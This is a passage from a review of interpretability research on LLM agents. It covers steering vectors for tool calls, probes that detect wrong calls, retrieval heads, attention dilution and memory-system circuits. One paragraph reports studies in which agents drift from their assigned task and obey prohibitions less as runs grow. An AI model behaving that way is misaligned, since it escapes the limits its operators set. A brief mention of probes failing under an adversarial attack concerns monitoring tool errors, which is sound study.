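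The researchers call this a gap between knowing and doing. When they made Qwen3-8B follow the first probe, its errors fell from 41.6% to 9.4% on held-out arithmetic problems and from 30.5% to 19.9% on factual questions. The information is therefore useful, but they trained the probe on the correct choices, so it may combine clues that the model itself never combines. The same gap would then appear even if the model had not represented that it needed a tool.

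Most of these tasks require a single choice. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) studied records of multi-step runs and read the model's activations just before each action. Their probes on sparse-autoencoder features predicted whether the next step required a tool, with 75.3% accuracy for GPT-OSS-20B and 71.4% for Gemma 3 27B. GPT-OSS missed 34.2% of the necessary calls, and the probe flagged about three quarters of those.

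Probes on the raw activations were more accurate, but Tatsat and Shater preferred features because people can inspect them. The strongest features for GPT-OSS responded to numbers and legal language, which suggests that the probe is partly detecting topics that often require a tool. Zeroing the ten strongest features reversed the probe's prediction in 4 of 10 cases, but the researchers did not test whether the model would have acted differently, so this is still readout evidence.

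### Steering the call rate

In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) found a similar direction without using pairs of verbs. They ranked ordinary questions by the probability of a tool call and subtracted the average activation of the lowest-ranked questions from that of the highest-ranked ones. Adding twice this vector raised the call rate in Qwen3-4B from 7% to 82%, and subtracting the same amount reduced it to zero. The method worked in all five models they tried and for six tools they had not used to find the direction.

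When the model had a working search tool, steering raised its accuracy on obscure factual questions from 29% to 56%, with about 1.1 searches per question. But too much steering produced malformed calls or calls to tools that don't exist. The steering vector had little effect on which tool the model chose. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) studies that choice.

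*ASA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen2.5-1.5B, which calls tools too rarely. A probe almost perfectly separated requests that needed a tool from those that didn't, yet the model made fewer than one in five of the necessary calls. Adding a steering vector on every prompt to encourage calls raised false calls from 15% to 50%. The researchers therefore added the vector only when a probe gave a high probability that a tool was needed, and subtracted it when the probability was low.

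This reduced false calls to 5% and raised the F1 score, which combines missed and false calls, from 0.18 to 0.50. The model still missed about two thirds of the necessary calls. If it had already decided to make them and only failed to act on that decision, steering should probably have recovered more of them.

### Is one direction the mechanism?

The best evidence that later layers use the direction comes from another experiment by Gong and colleagues. In layers 20 to 23, they replaced the feed-forward outputs of analysis prompts with those of action prompts, which raised the call rate from 3% to 95%. When they then restored only the activation's original position along μ̂ at layer 24, which is a single number, the call rate fell to zero. When they instead restored everything except that number, the call rate was 99.5%.

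The reverse swap fits the idea that the model calls the tool by default. Swapping feed-forward outputs from analysis prompts into the action prompts moved the activation about three quarters of the way along μ̂ towards the analysis value, but the model still called the tool 93% of the time. It seems to call the tool unless the activation moves most of the way to the analysis value.

One automated search for the underlying circuit found a core of 18 components in Qwen3-8B. Copying their outputs from action prompts into analysis prompts recovered the whole effect, but random sets of 18 components recovered 98% of it. The test therefore barely distinguished the core from a random set, and it gives little evidence that the circuit is compact.

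A second method kept only the most important connections between components. With 2,000 connections, the circuit included the whole core but recovered none of the effect. Recovering 81% of the effect took 100,000 connections among 1,075 components, which is most of the model's attention heads and feed-forward layers. The computation behind the choice is spread widely, even though its result is easy to control at one point.

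Chen and colleagues found that the direction may not fully describe even the result. They set the activations for every prompt to the same position along the direction, then varied that position. In Gemma-4-E4B, the call rate ranged from 1% to 100%. In Qwen3-4B, it reached only 16%, compared with 82% when they added the vector. They suggest that the choice in Qwen3-4B also depends on other information in the activation. The comparison isn't exact, because adding the vector may have pushed the activations further along the direction.

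The direction may also vary with the kind of task. Wang and colleagues fitted separate vectors for code, mathematics, search and translation. The overlap between different vectors ranged from 0.03 to 0.42, where a vector's overlap with itself is 1. A vector fitted to all the tasks together steered the model better than the separate vectors, so the tasks probably share a component in addition to having their own.

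*When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) adds that steering studies have mostly tested choices between two options, such as whether to call a tool or which of two tools to call. A steering direction will appear to control the model's decision more completely in these tests than it would if the agent could choose from its full range of actions.

In Qwen3-8B, later layers use the direction, and changing it changes whether the model calls a tool. But the direction only summarizes what many earlier components have computed, so it doesn't explain how the model compares a request with a tool description. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that explicit and implicit requests may lead to the same state in different ways. In the τ²-Bench conversations, Qwen3-8B still made nearly two thirds of its calls when the researchers subtracted the vector, and the cause of those calls is still unknown.

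## How does a model choose which tool to call and what to pass to it?

Gong and colleagues found a vector that controls whether a model calls a tool. To call one, the model must also write the tool's name and arguments. For "What is the weather in Tokyo?", the name might be `get_weather` and the argument "Tokyo". Researchers can often switch the name by editing one activation, but they know much less about how the model produces the arguments.

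### One vector per tool

*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* describes how to read and switch the name. The researchers made a list of 15 everyday tools, such as `get_weather`, `send_email` and `translate`. Each prompt contained the list and a request, and ended with the opening of a tool call, so that the model's next word would be a tool's name. For two or three requests per tool, they recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt and took the average:

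v_a = (h_1 + … + h_n) / n

Here v_a is the tool vector for tool a, and each h is the activation for one request that should call it. The researchers predict which tool a new request needs by finding the tool vector with the highest cosine similarity to the request's activation. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. On the 15-tool list, after they subtracted the average over all requests, this method picked the right tool 94% to 98% of the time.

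To switch a call from tool a to tool b, they add the difference between the two vectors:

h_new = h + α(v_b − v_a)

The number α, usually 0.7, sets the strength of the change. They make this change once, in the last layer at the last token of the prompt, and the model writes the rest of its answer normally. Fifteen tools give 15 × 14 = 210 ordered pairs. Each test used a request that was not included in the averages. Eight instruction-tuned models with 4 to 27 billion parameters wrote the target tool's full name in 56% to 78% of the pairs, compared with at most 1% without steering. Most targets did not suit the request, so these rates measure how well steering controls the name, not whether the call would be useful.

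Steering worked less well on real tools. On lists from τ-bench and ToolBench, a large collection of real APIs, the same eight models wrote the target's name in 31% to 53% of trials with newly worded requests. Longer lists also lowered the success rate, from 63–75% with 15 tools to 20–25% with 150 in the three models studied most closely.

### Does the vector show the choice or the topic?

A request about rain is enough to identify the weather tool, so the activations might predict the right tool because they represent the request's topic, even if the model has not yet chosen a tool.

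The researchers tested this by giving only the request to a sentence encoder, a small model that turns a sentence into a vector representing its meaning. On BFCL, a standard benchmark of function calls, the encoder identified the correct tool 87% of the time, compared with 58% to 76% using the activations of the three main models. On MetaTool, which offers ten similar tools per request, the encoder scored 75%, while the activations scored 43%, 72% and 77%. Accurately predicting the correct tool from a model's activations is therefore weak evidence that they contain a choice.

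A better test keeps the request the same while the choice changes. When the researchers shuffled the tools in MetaTool, the models sometimes gave a different answer. A predictor that sees only the request cannot account for this change. In Gemma 3 4B, the closest tool vector matched the answer for the current order 172 times and the answer for the other order 75 times. In Qwen 3 4B, the counts were 76 and 76. In Llama 3.1 8B, the counts were 92 and 80, too close to pass the test the researchers had fixed in advance.

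They also deleted the tool that a request needed. In 35 cases, the three models then named a different tool from the list. Activations from after the deletion predicted the replacement in 22 of these cases, and activations from before it in only 7. The activations therefore depend on the tool list as well as the request. They may still reflect how the model interprets the request given the list, which is not quite the same as deciding which tool to call.

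### Raising the score of one word

An edit at the last layer comes after all the attention heads, so later tokens cannot attend to it, and it changes only the scores for the next token. If the researchers steer from `get_weather` to `get_news`, the target begins with "get", which the model was going to write anyway. The model then uses the unedited prompt to finish the name as `get_weather`. Four of the 15 tool names began with "get", and steering did not switch any of the eight models from one of these names to another.

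This limits last-layer steering to at most 165 of the 210 pairs of starting and target tools, or 79%. Steering can reach each of the 11 tools with a unique first word from any of the 14 other tools, which gives 154 pairs. From each of those 11 tools, it can also reach at most one "get" tool, because the model always completes "get" the same way for a given request. That adds at most 11 pairs. The three strongest models reached between 161 and 163 pairs, so nearly all their failures came from tool names that share a first word.

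The same problem explains much of the poor performance on ToolBench, where the list had three tools in each of five domains and the tools in a domain shared a first token. Steering usually moved the model to the right domain, but to the exact tool only about a third of the time. In the three main models, steering with a vector built from each domain's average succeeded and failed in exactly the same cases.

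Steering might then only raise the score of one word. To test this, the researchers compared it with the "output direction", which they built from the model's output weights to raise the score of the target tool's first token. They also tested the steering vector after removing the part that directly favours the target tool's first token over the original tool's and rescaling the rest to the original length. The table shows how many of the 210 pairs each vector switched.

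| Model and layer | Steering vector | Steering vector with that part removed | Output direction | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 20 | 92 | 93 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 4B, last layer | 119 | 0 | 136 | 1 |
| Qwen 3 4B, layer 24 | 125 | 113 | 45 | 2 |
| Qwen 3 4B, last layer | 150 | 3 | 165 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 53 | 51 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, last layer | 125 | 0 | 159 | 2 |

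At the last layer, the output direction works better than steering, and steering fails without the part that favours the target's first token. That part hardly matters in the middle layers, so an edit there must change something that later layers use to arrive at the name. This is the best evidence that tool vectors capture part of the choice itself, although these edits switched fewer pairs. The researchers picked the middle layers because the difference was largest there, but steering also beat the output direction when they held out other requests.

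A patching experiment supports this conclusion. The researchers took two requests for which the model calls different tools and patched the difference between their activations, either in full or only along the steering direction. Across five models, the full patch had a clear effect at 29 layers, and patching only along the steering direction produced 30% to 84% of that effect. The rest of the difference also contributed, so the choice of tool is not encoded entirely in that one direction.

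### Which heads and layers carry the choice?

The researchers next swapped the outputs of individual attention heads and feed-forward layers, one at a time, between requests for different tools. They measured how much each swap changed the score of the original tool's first token, averaged over ten pairs of tools. In Gemma 3 4B, the largest effects came from attention heads in the middle of the network, including two in layer 17. The strongest head changed the score by 6.5, compared with 2.1 for the strongest feed-forward layer. In Qwen 3 4B, the strongest head and the strongest feed-forward layer each changed it by only about 0.4.

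They then swapped a whole layer's attention output at the last token of the prompt. Swapping layer 23 in Gemma recovered 44% of the gap between the two tools' scores, and swapping layer 24 in Qwen recovered 41%. Swapping feed-forward layers at the same depth recovered 2% to 3%. In both models, attention in the middle layers seems to bring much of the information about the tool to the position where the tool's name begins.

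Swapping the final feed-forward layer widened the gap by 24% in both models, contrary to expectation. This layer normally lowers the score of whichever tool scores highest, but the swapped-in version lowered the score of the other request's tool, which was already behind.

These results come from interventions, and the researchers do not claim that the components form a complete circuit. The swaps do not show which words the important heads attend to, or how the model compares a request with the descriptions of the available tools.

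### Can activations reveal a wrong call?

Tool vectors might also help predict mistakes. When a request is about equally similar to two tool vectors, the model is more likely to call the wrong tool. The researchers therefore ranked calls by the gap between the two highest similarities, treating a small gap as high risk.

They evaluated the ranking with AUROC (called AUC in earlier sections), the probability that a randomly chosen wrong call receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. For example, two wrong calls and five correct ones give ten comparisons. If the wrong call has the higher risk score in eight of them, the AUROC is 0.8. On BFCL, the gap's AUROC was 0.74 to 0.79 in three models.

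Most of this success came from how the researchers built the vectors. Some tools had no other example requests, so their vectors came from their descriptions. Nearly all the errors occurred on lists where at least two tools had example requests. A rule that checks only for such lists, without using the model, scored 0.72 to 0.75. Within those lists, the gap scored only 0.51 to 0.63. Each model made only 10 to 19 errors, so these figures are imprecise.

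Replacing the tool in suspicious calls caused more errors than it fixed. Among the 10% of Gemma 3 4B's calls with the smallest gaps, switching to the tool with the closest vector fixed one error and spoiled 19 correct calls. The researchers also tried replacement in a live agent on 20 airline tasks from τ-bench. The software switched the model's choice to the tool with the closest vector whenever the two differed and the arguments were compatible. Of the five models tested, the one with the largest drop went from 11 completed tasks to 5, and the one with the largest gain went from 10 to 11. No change was statistically significant, and 20 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate benefit or harm. The researchers did not steer the activations in this test, so the effect of steering in a live agent is still unknown.

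Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, trained a classifier to recognise wrong calls directly. They counted five kinds of error:

- calling a function that does not exist
- calling an unsuitable function
- giving invalid arguments
- leaving out required arguments
- making up a result instead of calling the tool

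The classifier labels a call right or wrong without distinguishing between these kinds. It does this before the software executes the call, using the last layer's activations at the function's name, across the arguments and at the closing bracket. The data came from a public set of function-calling conversations about calculations, personal finance, health, sustainability and shopping. A call counted as wrong if its function name or arguments differed from the reference answer.

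The classifier labelled 86% of calls correctly for GPT-OSS-20B, 73% for Llama 3.1 8B and 74% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Accuracy is a poor guide because most calls are correct. For Qwen, labelling every call correct would have been 83% accurate. The table compares the classifier with a baseline that asks the model for the same call three times and checks whether the answers agree. Recall is the share of wrong calls caught, and precision is the share of warnings that are right.

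| Model | Classifier recall | Classifier precision | Baseline recall | Baseline precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 53% | 86% | 79% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61% | 71% | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen 7B | 62% | 34% | 45% | 99% |

Healy and colleagues report 86% recall for GPT-OSS when comparing their classifier with the baseline, but this figure matches the average over correct and wrong calls. For wrong calls alone, the classifier does worse than the baseline in two of the three models. Its main advantage is that it needs only one attempt. Even these scores may be too high, because the results for GPT-OSS and Llama cover all 2,411 calls. They describe setting aside 20% of the calls for testing, so the full count suggests that the results include training examples.

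In later work, a simpler signal than probes did at least as well: the average entropy of a call's tokens, which measures how uncertain the model was as it wrote them. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) compared the two in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* On ordinary tasks in three models, the probes had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.70 and entropy scored 0.72 to 0.80, but the differences were not statistically significant. In one type of attack on Qwen2.5-14B, the probe fell to 0.43, worse than chance, while entropy scored 0.76. The comparison favours entropy somewhat, because entropy is computed from the finished call, while the probe reads the activation before the call begins.

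Very high recall can also be misleading. *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (Noël, 2026) measures how smoothly activations vary between tokens that attend to one another. A single threshold on this measure caught 213 of Llama 3.1 8B's 217 wrong tool calls, or 98%. But only 23.6% of its warnings were right, so it must have flagged about 900 of the 1,000 calls. If it had flagged every call, 21.7% of its warnings would have been right.

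### The arguments follow the name

When steering makes a model name a different tool, the arguments often change to match. On a question about Apple's stock price, steering Gemma 3 4B from `get_stock_price` to `search` made it write "Apple stock price" as the search query. On the request "Set alarm for 7am", steering to `get_stock_price` made Gemma write the unrelated ticker "AAPL" and Llama 3.1 8B invent the ticker "ALRM".

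The target tool's name is enough to explain why the arguments change under steering, so the steering vector need not carry information about them. In a control, the researchers wrote the target's name into the prompt and left the activations unchanged. They tested 30 pairs of tools and counted the calls whose arguments fitted the target's format. Gemma 3 4B produced such arguments in 70% of cases with either method. Qwen 3 4B did so in 27% of cases with the name supplied and 23% with steering. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 53% and 43%, but the two methods were equal on the pairs where steering had switched the name.

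Models also rely on familiar argument names. When the researchers kept the tools' names but replaced argument names such as "location" with labels such as "p1", the share of correctly formatted calls fell to 10% in Gemma, 0% in Qwen and 30% in Llama.

Steering failed to change the value of an argument. The researchers tried to change "Tokyo" to "Paris" in Gemma 3 4B while keeping the same tool, but none of 30 attempts changed any value. They edited only the last token of the prompt, before the model had written the tool's name. An edit at the position where the model writes the city might work, but they did not test this.

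### When one call needs another's output

In a longer run, many argument values come from the results of earlier calls. An agent handling a return might look up a customer, then use the customer's ID to find an order. In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) tested whether a model's activations show which calls depend on which.

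Researchers ran Qwen3-32B as a customer-service agent on the retail tasks in τ-bench. They counted a later call as dependent on an earlier one if its arguments contained at least four consecutive characters from the earlier call's output. Of the 1,129 pairs of calls from 105 runs, 286 were dependent. A linear probe received the activations at the end of both calls and predicted whether the second depended on the first.

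The probe's AUROC was 0.869, but much of that performance is possible without the activations, because calls in customer service tend to follow a standard order. A predictor using only the positions of the two calls and the number of calls in the run scored 0.792. Adding the tools' names raised the score to 0.823, and adding overlapping text raised it to 0.830. The activations therefore add information, but less than the 0.869 alone suggests. The probe also reads the second call after the model has written its arguments, so its success does not show that the model planned the dependency in advance.

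Indirect dependencies were easier to decode. If the first call supplies a value to the second and the second supplies one to the third, the third depends indirectly on the first. The AUROC for such pairs was 0.986, compared with 0.823 for position alone. Sun and Kazakov caution that the negative examples were easier in this test. On a benchmark where the model writes all its calls at once, the activations gave no improvement over position alone.

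The probe seems to respond more to the structure of the calls than to the particular values. On another benchmark, the researchers replayed fixed runs and changed one tool's output. Swapping a value for another of the same type shifted the decoded dependencies by 0.02 standard deviations, while emptying the output shifted them by 0.70. Emptying the output also changes the text much more, so the size of the edit may explain part of the difference.

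Sun and Kazakov then patched activations at the earlier call, using 80 pairs of runs that differed in one dependency. The patch slightly shifted the probe's prediction at the later call, by at most 0.008, but the agent's next call never changed. The same was true in Llama-3.3-70B. A probe can read the dependence between calls from the activations, but there is no evidence yet that the model uses this representation to fill in an argument.

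None of these studies traced how a value gets from a request or an earlier result into an argument. An induction head like the one in the "Aunt Sally" example could plausibly copy exact values, such as order numbers. Copying alone cannot explain values that the model converts, as when Qwen 3 4B turned "7am" into "07:00", or values that it makes up, such as Llama's ticker. To trace the path, researchers would need to patch the tokens of the original value and follow the effect to the position where the model writes the argument. They would also have to explain how the model finds the right value among similar ones, such as two order numbers in the same result.

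## How does a model find earlier information in a long context?

To make a tool call, an agent may need an order number that appeared thousands of tokens earlier, in the result of another call. The context window serves as the agent's working memory. Everything in it remains available, but the model's attention heads have to find the relevant part again for each new token.

### Queries, keys and values

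An attention head computes three vectors from the residual stream at each position. The query represents what kind of information would be useful there, the key represents what kind of information the position contains, and the value is what the head can copy from it. The head takes the dot product of the current query with the key at each position so far, which gives a score s for that position. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights:

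a_i = e^(s_i) / Σ_j e^(s_j)

The head then multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the results and writes a transformed version of the sum to the current position.

The attention weights always add up to 1, so more attention to one position leaves less for the others. Suppose the token the model needs has a score of 10, and 1,000 irrelevant tokens each have a score of 0. The needed token then gets 96% of the attention. With 10,000 irrelevant tokens, it gets 69%. Adding just three other tokens that score 10 to the original 1,000 irrelevant ones reduces its share even more, to 25%.

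### Copying a repeated pattern

At the second "Aunt", the induction head in the "Aunt Sally" circuit finds the first "Sally" because its query matches keys at positions whose previous token was "Aunt". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the general rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. Given the string "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the rule produces "sat on the mat", one token at a time. It works for any pair of tokens, including random pairs that never occurred together in training.

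Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads may account for most of a model's ability to predict text better as its context grows. The evidence is causal and strong for small models without feed-forward layers, but mostly correlational for large ones. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later found that ablating the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but did much worse, so it probably had other ways to use the pattern.

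### Retrieval heads

Induction depends on a repeated token, but a question about a long document may share few words with the answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that copy the answer in this situation. They hid a sentence, the "needle", in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked a question about it. A head counts as copying a token if, when the model writes that token, the head attends most to the same token in the needle. The head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that it copies.

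The researchers averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model and called heads with an average above 0.1 retrieval heads. Only 3% to 6% of heads qualified. When they disabled the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50%. Disabling random heads had a much smaller effect. Without its retrieval heads, a model still wrote fluently but made up an answer.

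Disabling these heads made little difference when Mistral-7B answered exam questions directly, but hurt its performance considerably when it wrote out its reasoning first. When it reasons in writing, the model has to refer back to the question and to its own earlier steps, as an agent must throughout a run.

Newer work confirms that retrieval heads exist but makes it harder to say which heads they are. Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, found that they made up 4% to 9% of heads in four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Disabling all 87 retrieval heads in one model cut its recall from 100% to zero, while disabling 87 random heads had no effect. But when Bayram used two methods to identify retrieval heads in Qwen2.5-7B, only 22% of the heads selected by either method were selected by both. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning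 and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that a test that counts only exact copying can miss heads that retrieve by meaning, for example when the model paraphrases a passage.

The active heads also change from one token to the next. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that an average of 13 retrieval heads were active at a time in Llama 3.1 8B, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads were active at least once. Disabling the heads active at each token did more damage than disabling the same number of generally high-scoring heads. The comparison favours the first method, because that method selects the heads attending to the token the model is about to write. Still, a fixed list of retrieval heads would probably leave out some that matter at a particular step of an agent's run.

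Most current models encode position by rotating parts of the query and key vectors as the position increases, some quickly and some slowly. Bayram found that zeroing the 32 slowest of the 128 dimensions in the retrieval heads reduced recall from 100% to 18%, while zeroing 32 random dimensions left it at 98%. The heads therefore depend on the slowly rotating dimensions, which still distinguish positions that are far apart.

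### Keeping two people and two drinks apart

If a text mentions both coffee and beer and the model has to work out who has which, finding the word "coffee" is not enough. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied this problem in short stories. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither can see what the other is doing. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains.

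Llama-3-70B represents the people, objects and drinks by their order of appearance. Carla is the second person, the cup is the second object and coffee is the second drink. The researchers call these labels ordering IDs. The model uses them in two "lookbacks", which work like pointers in a computer program:

1. As the model reads the story, the labels "second person" and "second object" reach the position of the word "coffee". Together they form an address. The label "second drink" is at the same position.
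2. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so copies of their two labels reach the last token of the prompt. These copies form a pointer.
3. Attention matches the pointer to the address and brings the label "second drink" to the last token.
4. This label becomes a new pointer. Attention matches it to the same label at "coffee" and brings back the word itself.

An induction head can find its target because a token repeats. In a lookback, the model copies the same label to two places so that attention can later connect them.

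Patching provided the best evidence for the intermediate label. The researchers wrote a second story in which Carla and her cup came first and the drinks were new, so the answer was "tea". They copied the activation at the last token from this story into the original one. When they did this after layer 56 of 80, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea", so the activation already contained the word. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the answer changed to "beer", which is wrong in both stories. This is expected if the activation contained the label "first drink", because the first drink in the original story is beer.

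Further patches located the other labels, so the researchers could follow the computation from the story to the answer. This is close to a traced path, but they did not identify the individual heads. They also ran each experiment on only 80 short stories, all of which the model had answered correctly, and each container received only one drink.

In an agent's log, the state of a file or an order can change many times, and none of these studies traced how a model keeps track of such changes. The closest test is a preliminary experiment in *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), where an agent had to track a hidden counter with five possible values. On an eight-step task, a linear probe on a 3-billion-parameter model read the counter with 61% accuracy, compared with 20% by chance. Models fine-tuned to report the counter did worse as the number of steps grew, and larger models did no better.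 Because the probe only reads information from the model's activations, it does not show that the agent used the counter to choose its actions.

### Outdated values compete with current ones

A log that records every change also contains outdated values. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) measured the effect of such competing values in five models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended with a request for the code.

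Qwen2.5-1.5B answered at least 96% of questions about a word's code correctly, even when 32,000 tokens of neutral text surrounded the statement that gave the code. When similar statements replaced the neutral text, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. Most of the drop came from statements that gave a different code for the same word. On shorter prompts, the five models tested were 97% to 100% accurate without a conflicting statement and 25% to 52% accurate with at least one.

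Some of this loss is unavoidable, because nothing in the prompt shows which code is correct. On Liu's logarithmic scale, a model that split its probability equally between two codes would lose ln 2, or about 0.69. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 1.37 with one rival code, so roughly half of its loss comes from the ambiguous question. In an agent's log, the latest value is usually the right one. Liu cites earlier work in which models had to give the latest value, but their accuracy still fell towards zero as updates accumulated.

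Attention on the correct statement explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the loss, while prompt length explained 2% to 8%. Liu did not change the attention to test whether it caused the loss.

### Why early instructions lose influence

Diluted attention could also explain why instructions at the start of a run lose influence, which may be one reason agents drift from their assigned task. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) proposed this explanation after tracking an attention head in LLaMA2-7B through 12 conversations. The head's share of attention on the opening instructions dropped sharply from one turn to the next.

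Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured how much of a prompt remains in the activations. Xiang placed two different prompts before the same text and compared the activations t tokens later. The text is identical, so any difference must come from the prompts. Beyond the first layers of trained models, the difference shrank roughly in proportion to

t^(−α), with α between about 0.55 and 0.7

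If α is 0.6, about a quarter of the difference remains ten times as far into the text. The prompt can influence later positions directly, when they attend to it, or indirectly, when they attend to tokens in the text that already carry information from it. The prompt's share of attention shrinks as the text grows. With uniform attention, a prompt of P tokens would get P / (P + t) of the total after t tokens of text.

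Xiang then raised the attention scores of the prompt's tokens to cancel the dilution. This stopped or reversed the decay, which is evidence that dilution causes it. A milder version of the intervention made models follow instructions better but also made them repeat the instructions in their answers. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters. The text after each prompt was unrelated to it, so the experiment could not show whether an instruction attracts more attention when it becomes relevant again.

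In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) ran a similar comparison on agents in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. Llama-3.1-70B wrote a plan near the start of each task. They replayed the same run with and without the exchange that contained the plan, and compared the activations just before each action. The average cosine distance was 0.45 before the first action after the plan and 0.11 before the second. The model may still have been using the plan, because its later reasoning, which both versions included, could repeat parts of it. In Qwen3-32B, the difference grew during the run.

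In a separate test, the agent completed 57% of its tasks with the full history and 22% when the software kept only the opening instructions and the last four messages. When the software also kept the plan, the agent completed 21%. The agent probably needed the observations and actions that the software had removed.

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports, from 4,416 trials, that agents comply less with prohibitions as a conversation goes on but keep complying with positive requirements. Simple dilution should instead weaken all early instructions in much the same way. One possible reason for the difference is that each time an agent meets a positive requirement, it leaves a new example in the log that it can copy later, whereas obeying a prohibition leaves no such example. The trials measured only behaviour, so they cannot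 test this explanation.

### Finding a fact without using it

When an agent makes a mistake, it may have failed to find a fact, or it may have found the fact and not acted on it. *DySCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on following a path through a long list of links. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, the model's accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps, the retrieval heads still ranked the correct link in the top 5%, but the share of attention on it dropped sharply.

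The researchers used these heads to select relevant tokens, then raised those tokens' attention scores in every head. This improved results on two long-context benchmarks by up to 25% in relative terms, so the model had been underusing information that its retrieval heads could partly locate. The top 5% is a loose standard, though, since it would include 50 links in a list of 1,000.

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) makes a stronger case that models can find information and still fail to use it. Models that could reproduce all the relevant evidence word for word still failed tasks that they could solve in a short prompt. Performance fell even when the researchers hid the extra tokens from attention. Liu found the same drop on exam questions but disputes what it shows. In the secret-code task, hiding 32,000 tokens of neutral text lowered accuracy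 by 46 percentage points, while leaving the text visible did not lower it at all. Hiding tokens leaves a long gap in the position numbers, and models do not encounter such gaps in training. Length may still impair reasoning, but hiding tokens is a poor way to measure the effect.

Hong, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement*, looked for both kinds of failure in agents. For each agent, software retrieved a record of a similar task from a store outside the context and added it to the prompt. Disabling the five or ten heads that attended most to the relevant parts of the records removed most of the records' benefit, while disabling random heads had little effect.

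In one failed run, the agent should have heated a mug with the microwave but opened the microwave instead. Its retrieval heads attended to the right step of the record, but that step contained misleading wording about opening the microwave, which probably caused the error. In another run, the agent should have put bread on a countertop but went to a different countertop. Its retrieval heads had followed the record closely for the two previous steps, then failed to attend to the step the agent needed.

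The first case looks like a failure to use what the heads retrieved, and the second like a failure to retrieve. But attention shows only where a head read from, not what later layers received. Researchers could test the diagnosis in the microwave case by patching in the heads' outputs from a run with clearer wording and checking whether the agent then heats the mug.

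## What happens inside a model that writes to and reads from a stored memory?

A model can attend only to what is in its context window, so an assistant that should remember next month which car a user drives needs a store outside that window. Software keeps short notes in a database and adds the relevant ones to later prompts. In many systems the model writes these notes itself, and a mistake in a note may show up only weeks later, when the model gives a fluent but wrong answer.

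In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) traced circuits in language models that write to and read from a stored memory. They mainly studied mem0, a widely used open-source memory system, running on four Qwen3 models ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

### Three calls to one model

The version of mem0 in the study uses the language model in three separate calls, each with its own prompt:

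1. **Write.** The model reads a conversation and extracts facts about the user, such as a planned trip to Hawaii.
2. **Manage.** The software looks up the five stored facts most similar to each new one. The model compares the new fact with a stored one and chooses ADD, UPDATE, DELETE or NONE. The last option leaves the stored fact alone.
3. **Read.** When the user asks a question, the software looks up five facts and the model answers from them.

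The software finds the closest facts with a separate embedding model, a sentence encoder, so the language model plays no part in the lookups. The three calls share no activations, so only text passes from one to the next.

In one example, the store held a fact about the user's car, and the new fact was a preference about hiking. The 0.6-billion-parameter model output UPDATE, which overwrote the car fact with the hiking preference. The 8-billion-parameter model output NONE, which left the car fact in place. Because UPDATE is a valid command, the error goes unnoticed until the user asks about the car.

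### From 200 graphs to one circuit

An attribution graph explains one prompt, but Mao and colleagues wanted a circuit for each kind of call. They simplified the prompts so that the next token reveals the result. The manage prompt, for example, stops just before the name of the action. They then followed four steps, using the transcoders released with *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*:

1. Build an attribution graph for each of 200 prompts per call and model, all from cases that the model handled correctly.
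2. Count which features recur across the graphs. This leaves 50 to 200 features.
3. Follow the strongest connections from input to output to find a typical path.
4. Zero the ten most recurrent features on 60 held-out prompts, and measure how much the probability of the model's own top token changes. Do the same with random active features from the same layers.

The last step produces the causal gap:

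gap = |Δp_circuit − Δp_random|

Each Δp is an average change in probability. For the manage call in the smallest model, zeroing the circuit features lowered the probability by 0.209, while zeroing random features raised it by 0.050. The gap is therefore |−0.209 − 0.050| = 0.259. A gap near zero means zeroing the ten chosen features has about the same effect as zeroing random ones.

### The manage circuit appears first

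| Model | Write | Manage | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.142 |
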